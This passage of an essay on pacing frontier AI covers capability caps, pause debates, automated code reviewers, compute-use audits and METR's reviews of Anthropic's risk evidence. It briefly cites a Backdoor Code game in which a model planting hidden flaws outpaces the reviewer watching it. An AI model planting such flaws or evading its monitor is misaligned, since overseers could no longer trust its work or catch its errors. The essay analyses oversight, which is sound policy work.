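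He also worries that restraint could concentrate power. A rule that only forbids further progress is fairly easy to design. An international body that also allows safety research and approves new steps would have to evaluate models, and he thinks it would struggle to do so unless countries shared their algorithms. That could push development into a single centralised project. A relative cap fully faces this problem, because somebody has to approve every rise. OpenAI makes the converse argument that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

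Carlsmith also worries about losing ground to authoritarian governments and about building up an overhang of stored progress. If years of that progress arrived in a few months, society would have little time to adapt. A badly run attempt at restraint might also provoke a backlash without making anybody safer. He still favours a serious effort at restraint, and he thinks the political will for it might change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

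Amodei wants to slow AI development but not stop it. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they can't. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he wants the law to block the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to a relative cap, except that improvements in security, as well as in supervision, can count towards the next increase in capability.

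Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this falls well short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming slowly only if China seemed determined to race. The disagreement largely depends on how long it takes to learn to build and supervise such systems. A domestic slowdown might be enough if it takes a year or two, but only an agreement that includes China could provide ten years.

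Another option is to strengthen supervisors instead of capping the models. This doesn't reduce the models' performance or put a developer behind its rivals, and companies want better reviewers anyway. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chatbot website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer would have helped, but most of the bugs would still have gotten through. Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

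Better supervisors take time to build, and models are improving quickly. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, if a better monitor takes a year to build, the model it has to watch will by then have made gains that used to take two years. Some of that progress will also help the monitor, but in Engels and colleagues' Backdoor Code game, extra ability helped the model planting flaws much more than the reviewer. So even a developer that relies on better supervisors may need a cap while it builds them, and it can't raise the cap until its supervisors improve.

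### What developers have done so far

There are few public examples of developers showing restraint. OpenAI's September pause is evidence that a leading developer will accept some loss on its own, at least for a limited time after an embarrassing failure. Constantin reports that OpenAI argues developers need shared rules so that cautious ones aren't left behind.

Anthropic had moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A company that makes such a commitment promises to accept the zero in the payoff table. The reasons Amodei gave in November for opposing a pause fit that reading, since the first is about who would get ahead.

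Yet Anthropic has also slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November, eleven days after a record stock market debut that raised $81 billion, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, the company will also try out Amodei's proposed waiting period before using new frontier models in capability research, starting with 14 days.

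Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later training anyway. Anthropic's loss curve includes an unreleased model from November, which fits that suspicion but doesn't confirm it. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

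The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time such steps would gain. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) also propose a stronger step, which would let a developer use no more than 15% of its computation to improve capabilities.

| Step | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
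| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| A 15% limit on computation for capability research, from January 2027 | Runaway progress driven by AI research | About a year |

These are forecasts from the group's own modelling, with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. A six-week delay has so little effect because the company's researchers keep working, and the delayed model benefits from what they learn. The company may lose much closer to six weeks against its competitors, since customers have to wait for the finished model. Anthropic may therefore have given up a fair amount commercially to gain a few days, although better protection for the model's weights could be reason enough for the delay.

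Governments have so far added little pressure. Around the start of October, AI company leaders signed a safety accord with the American president. Amodei says it encouraged steps like Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, describes the accord as only "morally binding", so a company that broke it would risk little beyond its reputation. Newton adds that limits on model capability would need means of enforcement that don't yet exist, that no single company or country could impose such limits, and that the American government actively opposes them.

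Each company decided for itself how long to pause. Neither has yet had to keep a model at an agreed capability level while a rival's model surpassed it.

### Counting what the computers are doing

A limit on capability research needs a definition that companies can't evade. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements. Restricting the defined activities must substantially slow AI progress. It must still do so when companies relabel or rearrange their work to avoid the limit. And reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it contributes to AI progress.

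Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition, because it lets companies use the rest of their computation for safety research and for giving outsiders access to their models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability work than exempt real capability work. They also don't much mind how the definition treats activities that use little computation.

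This caution makes supervision harder to improve. Suppose the company trains a reviewer to find hidden flaws in code. The same model could score patches while a new coding agent trains, so a strict auditor might count the reviewer as capability work. The limit would then slow the research that the company needs to raise its cap. Westover and Sheffield suggest that, if the definition proves too hard to apply, regulators could remove the exemption for narrow safety work, which would make this problem worse.

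*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how an auditor could check such a limit. The company logs every job on its chips, recording who ran it, when, with which model and data, and which other jobs it started. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. About every two weeks, the company publishes the totals, and an outside auditor verifies them.

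In one example, a company that slows down cuts capability research from 64% of its computation to 19% and raises the share spent on serving customers from 19% to 51%. That would partly make up for falling behind, since the company could sell far more use of its existing models while it waited.

The report would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capability category, picked at random in proportion to the computation they use. If disguised capability work made up 10% of the computation outside the category, the sample would have a 96% chance of including some of it. At 1%, the chance would be 26%. The auditor would still have to recognise the disguised work in the sample.

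Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough against a company under pressure to cheat. They worry most about companies using outside computers that don't appear in the log, or misclassifying capability work, perhaps without lying outright. They think further measures could let an auditor keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computation, a company that reports 15% on capability research might be using 21%, or 40% more than the limit allows.

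Even a perfect audit of this kind would check only how fast a developer is trying to advance, not whether the company's reviewer can still judge its agents. The measures of agent oversight that Anthropic proposed in September could help with that, such as its figure for the bugs its automated reviewer would have caught. Because the company chooses such figures itself, an outsider needs to see the data behind them.

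### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's reviews show how much difference outside access can make. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely graded questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

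The disagreement mattered more by November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold can't restrain a developer that doesn't notice crossing it, or that has a commercial reason to interpret unclear evidence in its own favor.

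For its main assessment, METR interviewed staff and saw scores for unreleased models and data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the use of computation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that the pace of progress had doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of that speed-up to AI's help with research. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which suggests that the speed-up is hard to judge from outside.

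Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version, but its agreement with METR let METR state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and indicate which findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, though they have to trust METR's judgement of ambiguous evidence they can't see. Mowshowitz notes that the missing parts include the analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further, which anyone deciding whether to impose a cap would want to read.

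A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the missing material in late November. In reply, White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give it even to the committee, again because it could help competitors. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Competition is a good reason not to publish the material, but a legislature or regulator could read it in confidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena it.
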